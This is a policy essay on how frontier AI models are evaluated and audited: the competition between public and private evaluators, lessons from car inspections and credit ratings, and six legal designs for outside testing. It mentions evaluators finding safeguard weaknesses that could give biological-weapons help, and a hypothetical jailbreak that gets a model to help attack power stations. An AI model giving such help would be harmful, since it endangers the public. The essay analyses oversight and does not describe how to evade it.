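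The proposal would also give AISI an interest in the success of the AI assurance industry. MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee hope that its services will become a valuable British export. If AISI helped build up assurance firms and then found that one had passed a dangerous model, criticising that firm publicly would hurt the industry AISI was supposed to promote. CAISI already has a similar conflict of interest involving American AI developers. AISI could limit the problem by setting the technical requirements and leaving promotion to another department.

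Another proposal is for AISI to work on verification technology, such as devices that could show whether a data centre had kept to an agreed limit on training. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest this as one of several research bets. tomsmilton, who discloses heading a Sheffield company that works on the technology, argues for it at length in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*. The leading American and Chinese developers might more readily accept a referee from a country that is home to neither group.

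### When filling gaps is enough

For most of these jobs, it is sensible for a public body to fill only the gaps that others leave. A body that provided only Inspect, secret tests of models' weapons-related capabilities and timely warnings would easily justify AISI's budget. But "only fills gaps" is a fair criticism if it means that a public evaluator should stay away from any model that others have already tested.

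According to CEPA, AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses that could have let users get help with biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all before releasing GPT-5 in 2025. OpenAI tests its own safeguards, so if a government body should strictly do only what nobody else does, AISI should not have done this testing. Another skilled private team might have found the same weaknesses, so the case is better evidence for having a second tester than for having a public one. However, AISI did the testing, and it did not charge OpenAI.

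A public body also needs to repeat some private evaluators' tests to tell which evaluators are reliable. Suppose it retests a random fifth of the models that a careless evaluator has passed, and catches 70% of the unsafe ones it retests. If the evaluator has passed ten unsafe models, the public body has a 78% chance of catching at least one. If the evaluator has passed only three, the chance falls to 36%, and retesting half of the models would raise it to 73%. Because there are few frontier models, retesting a fifth, which worked for factories in Gujarat, is probably not enough for AI.

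America's nuclear laboratories duplicate work in this way. Los Alamos and Livermore assess each other's warheads as well as their own, at considerable expense, even though both have cleared staff and decades of experience. AISI can't repeat every test, so the best ones to repeat are those where a wrong pass would do the most harm, plus a few that AISI picks at random so that no evaluator can predict them.

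## Competition between evaluators

An evaluator that retests models another evaluator has passed also competes with that evaluator. Evaluators compete for clients, access, staff and authority over methods, and the effects of competition depend on which of these they compete for.

Only evaluators that charge fees compete for clients. A client that has to convince sceptical customers may want the strictest evaluator, but a client that only needs a certificate will prefer a lenient evaluator. AISI, CAISI and METR don't charge developers, but they need access, and developers can offer more of it to evaluators who are discreet. Public evaluators also compete with each other for access. In 2024 Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told Politico that AI companies couldn't jump through hoops in every jurisdiction, and that Meta's principal relationship was with the American institute.

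Competition for staff pushes up pay and moves skills between organizations. CEPA thinks that AISI's recruits from Google DeepMind and other leading companies helped it win developers' trust, though each left a gap at a former employer. Authority over methods matters because whoever writes the standard test decides what everyone else looks for. In May 2026 NIST widened the work of its AI consortium, which writes early drafts of testing standards for private standards bodies to finish. The consortium also promotes the use of American AI, so other countries have reason to want their own say in the standards.

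### Why have several evaluators?

Evaluating different dangers requires different skills, and neither METR nor Apollo would be the obvious choice to test a model's knowledge of pathogens. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up AISI, told CEPA he doubted any single outside evaluator could set global standards.

Several evaluators are also harder to silence than one. When the White House told CAISI to stop publishing in June 2026, AISI and METR went on reporting on American models. In September, AISI couldn't get Mythos 5.1, although American organisations already had it. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) describes British fears that Washington would become the only reviewer of frontier AI. If a sole evaluator keeps its criteria secret, nobody else can show that they are wrong. The Trump administration had kept its AI security framework secret,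 and American groups on the left and right were asking at the time for it to be published.

A sole evaluator could also delay developers. The conservative newsletter amuse on X warns that a small company may run out of money while it waits for one of a few approved assessors, or never learn why it failed. It calls for assessors to publish their waiting times and give written reasons for their decisions. It also suggests letting developers carry valid results from one assessor to another, so that they don't have to repeat a year's work when they switch. This would make it easier for developers to leave slow or incompetent assessors, but also strict ones.

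### Garages that pass dirty cars

Most of the evidence on whether clients reward leniency comes from car inspections. Drivers want their cars to pass, and other people breathe most of the exhaust. Pierce and Snyder's *Discretion and Manipulation by Experts* counts 27 American states that license competing private firms to test emissions and 11 that run the stations themselves.

California used private garages to inspect cars, but state officials also stopped about 2,500 randomly chosen cars a year and tested them at the roadside, with no consequences for the drivers. *An Empirical Examination of Moral Hazard in the Vehicle Inspection Market* (Hubbard 1998) used data on individual inspections and found that garages helped cars to pass. Among comparable cars, inspectors at private firms cut the share that failed from about 40% to about 20%. The exception was newer cars at dealers, where owners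 had little to lose from a failure because a warranty covered the repairs.

Hubbard (2001), in *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?*, finds that garages inspected cars leniently to keep customers, even though they could have made money by failing cars and selling the repairs. Customers were 30% more likely to return to a garage that had passed their car than to one that had failed it. In the long run, failing one more car a month cost a garage about $98 a month in inspection revenue and $47 in profit.

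The roadside tests compare private inspectors with state ones, so they can't show the effect of an extra competitor. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied that effect directly, using 28 million emissions tests at 11,423 sites in New York State from 2007 to 2010. The state fixed the price of a test, so garages couldn't win customers by charging less. Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised the chance of a pass by slightly under 0.1 percentage points. Since 93% of cars passed, each additional competitor led garages to pass about one in every 100 cars that would otherwise have failed.

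Several details point to cheating rather than cleaner cars. Nearby competitors made no difference at the 442 sites that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, since those sites had no customers to lose. The effect of competition was also close to zero for cars built from 2001 on, whose tests were harder to fake. New garages, most of which closed within two years, responded to competitors at least three times as strongly as established ones.

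Competition had a much larger effect in Chile, where the government decides how many firms may inspect cars in each area. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) studied more than 15 million inspections of cars at least ten years old. When the government added a competitor in 13 areas, the existing firms' pass rate rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The pass rate for emissions alone rose from about 90% to 95%, so firms were failing about half as many cars for emissions. Pass rates began to rise six months before the new firm opened, perhaps because existing firms wanted to become known as easy places to pass. Nearby monitoring stations recorded about 20% more air pollution after a competitor arrived.

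Most of the harm in Chile came when a second firm entered the market, and later entrants added little. Barahona and colleagues think this explains the small effect in New York, where most garages already had competitors.

### Credit ratings after a third agency grew

Companies that issue bonds pay agencies to rate how likely they are to repay their debts. For decades Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated this business. Then a third agency, Fitch, increased its share of corporate bond ratings in the typical industry from under a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Because Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others, *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) could compare the older agencies' ratings in industries where Fitch had a large share with their ratings where its share was small.

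Where Fitch had a larger market share, the older rating agencies gave higher ratings, and those ratings were a worse guide to bond prices and future defaults. In one estimate, companies with low ratings were 7.7 times as likely as companies with high ratings to default within three years where Fitch's share was small, but only 2.2 times as likely where it was large.

Companies choosing lenient agencies can't explain this, because Moody's and Standard & Poor's rate almost every corporate bond sold publicly in the United States, whether or not the issuer pays. Becker and Milbourn think that competition reduced the future profits a good reputation could bring, so the agencies made less effort to protect their reputations. If they're right, competition between auditors could still do harm even if developers couldn't choose their auditors.

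This result is less certain than the ones on cars, because Fitch may have grown fastest in industries where ratings would have risen anyway. Becker and Milbourn ran several checks for this, but *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) reopened the question by controlling for differences between industries. The effect may also depend on who the new competitor is. According to *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers government debt from 2000 to 2016, the two older agencies' ratings were higher after Fitch gained market share but lower after a fourth agency, DBRS, did.

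Competition can also improve accuracy. Becker and Milbourn cite research finding that it improved stock analysts' forecasts. These analysts are paid indirectly by the investors who use their forecasts, and the investors learn quickly whether a forecast was right, whereas a rated bond may not fall due for 20 years.

### Evaluators with a handful of clients

The market for frontier AI evaluation resembles Chile's small markets more than New York's crowded ones, because only a few evaluators can test a model for any one danger. Adding a second evaluator could therefore greatly affect how lenient evaluators are. Losing a client would also hurt an AI evaluator far more than a garage, which has hundreds of customers.

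A lenient AI evaluator may be harder to detect than a lenient rating agency. Defaults are rare, but they are public and can show that a rating was too generous. If an evaluator wrongly passes a model that could help someone make a weapon, nobody may ever use it that way, and the mistake will not show in the evaluator's record.

Developers want honest answers about some faults. In Chile, competition also made vehicle safety checks more lenient, but Barahona and colleagues found no increase in accidents, possibly because drivers notice bad brakes and get them repaired anyway. An AI company likewise has good reason to find out whether its model leaks customers' data. It probably has less reason to look for harms that would fall on strangers and be hard to trace to the model.

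Evaluators that charge fees most resemble the garages in the car studies. AISI loses no income when a developer goes elsewhere, so in that respect it resembles the New York sites that tested their own vehicles and did not respond to nearby competitors. However, AISI can lose access, because developers decide how much of a model it may examine. The car studies have no equivalent of this control.

Barahona and colleagues recommend choosing a single firm for each area by public tender, so that firms compete for the contract rather than for drivers. Drivers in Chile would lose little. Inspections took about 26% less time after a competitor arrived, but some of that may have been because inspectors were less careful, and other measures of service did not improve. The loss would be greater in AI. The equipment for inspecting cars is fairly standard, but AI evaluators are still inventing their methods,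 and a monopolist might stop developing new ones. A compromise would be to tender the testing of one kind of danger for a few years at a time.

### A developer that picks its auditor

An example with invented numbers shows how much the choice of auditor can matter. Three auditors are equally well qualified, but two are strict and each pass 30% of unsafe models, while the third is lenient and passes 80%. Developers know which auditor is lenient, but the public doesn't. The example assumes that the auditors' mistakes are independent.

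If developers can choose their auditor, all 100 unsafe models will go to the lenient one, and 80 will pass. If developers can also try one auditor after another and publish only a pass, 90 will pass, because all three auditors would fail the same model only about 10% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.2). Even with only the two strict auditors to try, 51 unsafe models would pass, compared with 30 if each model had a single strict audit. Requiring developers to disclose every audit they begin would therefore help even in a market with no lenient auditor.

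Under random assignment, developers' preferences no longer matter. Each auditor, including the lenient one, reviews a third of the models, and about 47 unsafe models pass.

A public evaluator could instead retest a random fifth of the models that pass. If it is as strict as the two strict auditors, it would catch 14% of the unsafe ones (70% of a fifth), leaving 69 of the lenient auditor's 80. That is a small reduction for the effort, but the evaluator would have found 11 unsafe models passed by the same auditor, and a regulator could act on that. If the regulator put the lenient auditor out of business, developers would have to use a strict one.

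| Arrangement | Unsafe models that end up with a pass, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Developers try auditors until one passes the model | 90 |
| Developers pick the lenient auditor | 80 |
| The same, but a public evaluator retests a fifth of passes | 69 |
| Random assignment | 47 |
| Random assignment and retesting | 40 |
| Retesting continues after the lenient auditor loses its licence | 26 |

Retesting therefore helps mainly by exposing bad auditors or deterring them from being lenient. That takes time when there are only a few frontier models a year. Random assignment works from the first model but doesn't reveal which auditors are lenient, so it makes sense to use both.

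Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement that would stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors. The Federation of American Scientists goes further, proposing that a federal clearinghouse assign accredited auditors to developers. But developers would fund the system through an opt-in fee, and a company that expects to fail an audit has the strongest reason not to opt in.

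Customers could also punish leniency if they knew which auditors were strict. A developer with a safe model would then choose a strict auditor to prove its safety, and choosing a lenient one would look suspicious. Publishing retest results for each auditor would make this more likely.

### Does free testing drive out private evaluators?

A developer that gets a free evaluation from AISI might decide not to pay a private firm such as Irregular or Gray Swan for another. Losing this work could weaken the private evaluators that are supposed to check the same models, and their staff might leave the field.

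Free testing could also raise demand. A published failure shows customers that they need to worry, and free tools such as Inspect make it cheaper to start an evaluation business. Public evaluators also work with private ones and sometimes fund them, as AISI funds METR. In October 2026 Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, published 600 chemistry questions developed with CAISI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale tested about 30 frontier models on the questions and that the best model answered roughly 67% correctly. The models often answered even when they recognised that a question could have a harmful use.

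Britain has the largest public evaluator, so it is the natural place to look for crowding out of private firms. But its private assurance market seems healthy. The UK government found signs of growth at 80% of the country's specialised AI assurance firms, and says the market is larger, relative to the economy, than those of the United States, Germany or France. The government has also promised £11 million for new assurance methods, including some for the most capable systems.

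These figures are weak evidence about the frontier. They cover 2024, when AISI was barely a year old, and independent third parties make up only a small part of the market. Britain's large professional services industry would probably have produced many assurance firms even without AISI. Nobody appears to have measured how much paid work frontier evaluators gained or lost when governments began to test for free.

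Developers' behavior is the best clue to whether free government testing crowds out private evaluators. AISI and Irregular both tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI later brought in four private assessors, so a free government test evidently doesn't meet all of a large developer's demand. A smaller developer with less money might well use only the free test. Company-wide audits are less likely to be crowded out, since neither AISI nor CAISI offers them.

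### When two evaluators do the same work

Some duplication is wasteful. If five institutes run the same public questions on the same model, the last three will add almost nothing, and the developer's engineers will have had to help all five. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports a useful rule for avoiding this from France's institute for AI evaluation, which advises evaluators with limited resources to work out first which decision a test will inform and what result would change that decision.

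Attacks on safeguards are different, because two teams may find different weaknesses. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI have both worked with Anthropic and OpenAI on this. The overlap between two teams' findings can also indicate how much both have missed. Suppose AISI finds 12 weaknesses and CAISI, working separately, finds ten, four of which are also on AISI's list. CAISI has found a third of the weaknesses on that list. If its ten are also a third of all the weaknesses, there are about 30 in total. The two teams have found 18 between them, so about 12 remain. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The true number of weaknesses is probably higher, because both teams will tend to find the easy ones first, but neither team could have made this estimate alone.

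### One test or many?

Developers complain that public evaluators' tests are inconsistent as well as repetitive. Raconteur reports that OpenAI and Anthropic submitted models to AISI but objected that its tests and CAISI's were not standardised. CEPA fears that companies will face a patchwork of national tests, because Germany, Brazil, Israel and China have also set up institutes.

Developers' complaint that institutes use different tests is reasonable. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving a hacking task each time it tries. An institute that allows one attempt will report 20%, and one that allows ten will report 89%. Readers might think the institutes disagree about the model when they have only used different rules. But developers also have a selfish reason to want a single test, since they could prepare for it.

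Ten public bodies have worked on common methods since 2024 through what is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They held their first joint exercise in November 2024. *First steps for world’s AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty* (Hersey, 2024) treats that exercise and a joint British and American test of an Anthropic model as the first real sign of collaboration. The second exercise checked how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The third dealt with AI agents, and AISI lists every member except the United States as a participant.

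The network finished its first guidance on good practice in Seoul in July 2026. It covers how to choose tests that fit an evaluation's purpose, how to bring out a model's full ability, and which records to keep. To make results comparable, it also covers the settings a model runs in and the rules for scoring its answers. Members still have to decide how to test a whole system, with its tools and filters, rather than a model alone.

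This guidance makes it easier to compare evaluators without making them all run the same tests. If every institute used the same hacking tasks and those tasks left out attacks on cloud services, all of the institutes would miss the same danger. Canada's institute proposes that evaluators publish their aims and methods in full but withhold test questions that developers could train on and dangerous details.

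Evaluators could get most of the benefits of both approaches by running a small shared set of tasks alongside their own. If AISI and CAISI got different scores on the shared tasks, one of them would probably have a fault in its set-up. If their shared scores matched but they disagreed about how dangerous the model was, the cause would more likely be their own tests, and each could examine the other's findings.

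## Laws and bills that combine public and private testing

Developers still decide whether most outside evaluators can access their unreleased models, but lawmakers have begun to limit that choice. Between July and November 2026, Illinois and California passed laws on AI auditing, members of Congress introduced two bills, and six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The European Union already had a law that lets its officials test models themselves.

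These six designs give the state very different amounts of work. Under the White House Accord, each company picks its own auditor and the government does nothing. The American AI Security Act would have an intelligence agency test powerful models before release. The other four combine private testers with government rules, licences or powers.

### The White House Accord: a promise to hire an auditor

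The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is one page long and has no legal force. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. He called it "morally binding", and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) quotes him describing the approach as "self-policing".

IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* describes four layers of checks that the companies promised. Each company monitors its models during training and use, and an internal team makes sure that this monitoring works. An outside "auditor or evaluator" then assesses the same controls. A committee of independent board members receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

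The weakness is in the third layer. Schellman's chief executive criticised the accord's gaps over who may audit and what counts as independent. The National Law Review notes that the accord also sets no methods and does not require companies to publish the audit reports, and that no federal agency supervises it. A company could therefore keep its promise even if it hired a firm that had never tested a frontier model, gave it a week, and kept the report secret.

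Defenders of the accord can reply that its short list of duties will stay relevant longer than detailed technical rules, and that companies can act on it immediately. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which could fill some of the gaps, although the audited companies would then be writing their auditors' rules. The accord says it may make sense to turn the promises into law "over time". Anthropic has since voluntarily given METR far more access than the accord asks for, but the accord puts no pressure on a signatory that would rather do less.

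### Illinois: a compulsory yearly audit

Illinois was the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The act borrows heavily from California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents but not to hire an auditor. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement starts a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

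The auditor checks whether a large developer has followed its own "frontier AI framework", its plan for handling catastrophic risks. This is an audit rather than an evaluation. The developer hires the auditor, who must have no financial interest in it. Within 30 days, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted report and sends both to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, according to a summary by the technology vendor Carahsoft.

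Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company with revenue of $20 billion a year takes in $1 million in less than half an hour, so a bad report would probably hurt it more than the fine. A company can make the audit easier to pass by promising little in its framework.

Critics of compulsory audits worry that there are too few qualified firms. During the European debate, *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better* (Soder and Oueslati, 2025) responded that a legal requirement gives new firms the confidence to enter the market. Illinois has also given firms time to do so, since its audit requirement takes effect 18 months after the law was signed.

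A small number of audit firms may be enough. If the law covers ten developers and each audit takes one team three months, three teams could do all the audits within a year. Finding experts who own no shares in the developers will be harder. A mild shortage of auditors might help, since an auditor with plenty of other work has less reason to please a client. But Illinois does not license auditors, so a developer that can't find a good firm could hire a poor one.

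### California: rules for the auditors

California regulates auditors but doesn't require any developer to hire one, the reverse of Illinois. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* quotes Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote one of them, as saying that industry could not be left to "grade its own homework".

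Bauer-Kahan's law, AB 1405, sets up a public registry. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may carry out a "covered" audit, which examines the controls that a company needs in order to comply with California law. Mondaq describes the rules on independence:

- Auditors may not take a job if a financial, business or employment tie would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity.
- They may not review their own earlier work.
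- They may not assign anyone who, in the past 12 months, held major responsibility at the client for the subject of the audit.

Auditors must also keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the registry.

The other law, SB 813, creates a voluntary higher tier. An auditor that shows enough expertise in assessing AI risks can become an independent verification organisation, or IVO. The state's Government Operations Agency will write the criteria and the procedures for suspending an IVO, for reasons such as conflicts of interest, false statements or poor cybersecurity. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets an IVO take payment at market rates from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. This rule leaves a large gap, because an auditor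 paid the same fee for a pass or a failure may still pass a client to win next year's contract, as the Gujarat and car inspection studies suggest.

Under earlier versions of SB 813, preserved in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), private bodies approved by the state would have certified models. If a certified model then injured someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. In the final law, a past audit is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. The change gives developers less reason to pay for an audit. It also removes the danger that developers with something to hide, who would have gained most from the legal protection, would look for the most lenient certifier.

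Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom ordered officials to implement them sooner. They must now publish the criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027, eight months early, and open the registry in 2027 rather than by January 2029. The order also gave the agency until 16 November 2026 to advise, with outside experts, on stronger measures, including IVOs stationed in developers' offices and a government-verified "kill switch" for frontier models.

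Registration may favour established firms. Licensed accountants in good standing automatically satisfy some independence and reporting rules, so a large accounting firm with little knowledge of AI has less paperwork than a small specialist. Industry associations, including TechCA, opposed an earlier version of AB 1405, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405*. The burden still looks modest, because an auditor registers by describing its services, qualifications and procedures, and the agency must try to avoid making companies repeat similar audits. Small specialists can also use the IVO tier to show customers that they know more about AI than accountants do.

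### The FRONTIER Act: verifiers who can lose their licence

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bill in Congress, would require outside checks nationwide and license the organisations that do the most demanding ones. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that it went to two House committees that day, and Congress was still considering it in late October. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

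The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It sets duties according to the developer's size over the previous three years.

| Size of developer | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | A yearly audit of whether it followed its own safety framework |
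| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | The same audit, plus continuing assessment by a licensed IVO of whether its safety measures are good enough |

Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, answers complaints about red tape by pointing out that the bill targets only a handful of companies and spares start-ups, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). But a developer has to meet both thresholds, so a company that had spent $15 billion on AI and sold almost nothing would need neither an audit nor an IVO, however capable its model. Officials could raise the thresholds but not lower them, even if cheaper training methods let smaller developers build models with dangerous abilities.

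An IVO would decide whether a developer has reduced the risk of catastrophe to an acceptable level. A catastrophe here means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The risk is acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh it. Suppose a model is expected to bring $20 billion in benefits but has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes. Many people would reject that trade-off, and few evaluators are trained to estimate either number. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that even building an evaluation that reliably measures what assessors want is notoriously difficult. This difficulty affects all six designs, but it affects the FRONTIER Act most because an IVO has to judge overall risk.

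The bill is stronger on access and reporting. A very large developer would have to give its IVO prompt access to unredacted records, staff and systems, including for models it uses only internally. At least every six months, the IVO would send a report to the developer and the government at the same time, so the developer could not ask for changes first. The developer would then publish a redacted copy within 30 days, and an official could review the redactions.

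A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the IVOs. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if a model it had verified turned out to be too dangerous, unless the IVO had reported the fault and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored. An IVO would therefore have a strong reason to report faults, and perhaps to list every conceivable fault to protect itself. The threat of losing the licence matters more because victims of a disaster could sue an IVO only for wilful misconduct.

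Developers would still choose their own IVO and presumably pay it, since the bill names no other source of money. The bill would not stop a developer from replacing a strict IVO with a more lenient licensed one. As partial remedies, the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time to check an IVO's findings, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report each year on how many IVOs there are and how independent they remain from the industry. The bill gives CAISI no part in the extra assessments, although CAISI is in the same department as the Under Secretary.

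The new office looks weak. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that the bill establishes the office in a single line of its definitions. The Under Secretary who heads it would judge whether evaluators are independent, but would have little independence because the Commerce Secretary would appoint them with no fixed term. The only fee in the bill covers the cost of registering developers, yet the office would have 180 days to write the rules for licensing IVOs. Congress could fund the office separately, and a later draft could protect its head.

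Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed the idea of licensed verifiers, supports the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies close gaps earlier. The current draft would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model only if a catastrophe was imminent. One objection to Fathom's proposal is that a government might use wider powers against a company it dislikes. The bill would make this emergency procedure the only way the federal government could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials who gave that reason could not use export controls, the method they used on Anthropic's models in June. They would have to explain their decision in writing and give the developer a hearing.

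The FRONTIER Act would also override similar state laws. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, so Illinois might never hold its first audit. Federal audits would start a year after enactment. The IVOs would probably start at least 18 months after enactment, because the government would first have to write the rules and license an IVO. California's two auditor laws might survive because they place duties on auditors, while the bill stops states from placing new duties on developers.

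### The European Union: outside evaluators and officials who can test

The EU's AI Act is the only one of the six designs that already combines private testing with a public body that has legal powers over frontier models. Since August 2026, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, has been able to demand documents and request access to a model, including its source code. It can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. If the Commission finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum is $600 million, 200 times the highest fine for a single violation in Illinois.

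A voluntary Code of Practice, finished in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to have independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they can't find a qualified evaluator after an early search, such as a public call lasting 20 working days. Soder and Oueslati had proposed almost the same exemption, with a four-week search, in March 2025. They compared AI with medical devices and machinery, and asked why syringes and boilers should need outside assessment when the most powerful AI models did not.

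Developers choose and pay these evaluators, and the EU does not license them. The exemption for companies that cannot find a qualified evaluator could also reward a half-hearted search, since nobody qualified may apply for a difficult job at a low fee. The AI Office could respond by testing the model itself, but it would need enough skilled staff.

Opponents argue that outside testing will delay products and hold back European innovation. Soder and Oueslati reply that most European companies build on other firms' models and are too small to demand proof of safety from a large American supplier. A compulsory assessment would give them that proof for a tiny fraction of what it costs to train a model. This reply addresses the expense of testing well but is weaker on delay, because a developer can launch in the United States first and leave European customers to wait.

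### The American AI Security Act: a spy agency tests first

The American AI Security Act would make the National Security Agency (NSA) the main tester. It would require a review much like the voluntary one in Trump's order of 2 June. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, introduced the bill with Mike Lawler, a Republican, on 10 November 2026, and it is now before two House committees.

Before releasing a covered model or a substantially changed version, a developer would give the NSA the model and information about its training, safety tests and release plans. The NSA would test for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days to do this and could take another 30. The developer would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before release. But if the government missed its deadline, the developer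 could release the model, according to MeriTalk.

The NSA is an awkward gatekeeper because it both protects American computer systems and breaks into foreign ones. If a new model finds an unknown flaw in widely used software, the NSA may want to exploit it rather than have the developer report it. Its tests would also be largely secret, so outsiders would struggle to tell whether a warning was well founded or came from a political quarrel.

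Gottheimer's supporters can answer that few organisations know as much about hacking as the NSA, and that its staff already have the clearances for secret tests. The deadline also stops the NSA from blocking a model by never finishing its review, but an overworked agency could let a dangerous model through by running out of time.

Delay is a bigger problem here than in the other designs. A developer that makes six substantial changes a year could face 180 to 360 days of reviews, though some reviews might overlap with each other or with the developer's own testing. The delay depends largely on how the Commerce Department defines a substantial change.

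### The six designs side by side

| Design and status | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Who licenses or can remove the evaluator | Compulsory access | What a bad verdict triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord: voluntary | Each company | The company | No licence; the company can replace it | None | A report to a board committee, which should see that the company fixes the problem |
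| Illinois SB 315: law, with audits from 2028 | The developer | The developer | No licence; the developer can replace it | What the yearly audit of its safety framework requires | A redacted public report; possible fines of $1 million, then $3 million |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405: law, with registration compulsory from 2029 | Any company that wants an audit | The company, but not by result | The state registers auditors, designates IVOs and can remove both | None | Recommended remedies; possible use in a lawsuit |
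| FRONTIER Act: bill | The developer; very large ones must also use a licensed IVO | The developer, presumably | The Commerce Department licenses IVOs and can revoke licences | Unredacted records, staff and systems | Recommended fixes and a report to the government; suspension if a catastrophe is imminent |
| EU AI Act: law, with a voluntary Code | The developer under the Code; the AI Office for its own tests | The developer under the Code; the EU for official tests | No licence; the AI Office picks its own experts | The AI Office can demand documents and access to the model | Orders to fix, restrict or withdraw the model; fines of up to 3% of revenue |
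| American AI Security Act: bill | Congress names the NSA | Taxpayers | Only Congress could replace it | The model, training information, safety tests and release plans | Recommendations that the developer must generally follow before release |

None of the six assigns private evaluators to developers at random, as the Gujarat experiment did. The AI Office and the Commerce Department could both check a private evaluator's work, but neither the EU law nor the FRONTIER Act requires regular checks.

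### A safeguard fails a week before launch

Suppose both bills have passed and every state law is fully in force. A week before one of the largest developers plans to launch a model, an outside evaluator finds a jailbreak that almost always gets the model to help with attacks on power stations. The developer wants to launch anyway and fix the safeguard later.

Under the White House Accord, the evaluator would report to the board committee. The committee might delay the launch, but the accord doesn't require a delay or set a deadline for fixing the problem. If the directors accept the company's plan, the model launches on Monday. The public may never hear about the problem, particularly if the evaluator has signed a non-disclosure agreement.

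In Illinois, whether a developer can be penalized for releasing a model whose safeguards have failed depends largely on the developer's own framework. If the framework rules out such a release, the launch would break the company's own rules and the attorney general could seek a fine. If it allows a release with repairs to follow, the developer may have done nothing wrong. In either case the auditor can't stop the launch, and the public might not read about the failed safeguards until the next yearly report.

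California's laws would not have required the developer to hire an evaluator. If it had hired one for a covered audit, the report would have to describe the fault and how to fix it. If attackers later used the model and victims sued, the report could hurt the developer by showing that it knew about the fault. Some companies might therefore prefer not to commission an audit, so in this respect voluntary audits work best for developers that expect to pass.

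If the IVO concludes that its last favourable report no longer holds, the FRONTIER Act gives it seven days to tell the government and the developer, so its warning might arrive on launch day. The developer then has up to three weeks to send the government its response and the IVO's opinion of that response, but neither the warning nor the response stops the launch.

On the fast route, the IVO decides that the jailbreak poses an imminent catastrophic risk. It must then refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, which leaves at least four days before the launch. The Secretary could suspend the release for up to 45 days while the developer makes repairs or asks for a hearing. The penalty for breaking the order would be up to $10 million a day, and anyone who deliberately broke it could go to prison for up to ten years.

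The IVO must then call the danger imminent, although nobody has yet used the model to attack anything. The Secretary, a member of the president's cabinet, must also agree, and may refuse for political reasons. An IVO may lose its client if it reports the danger, but it risks its licence if it stays silent and the model later does great harm.

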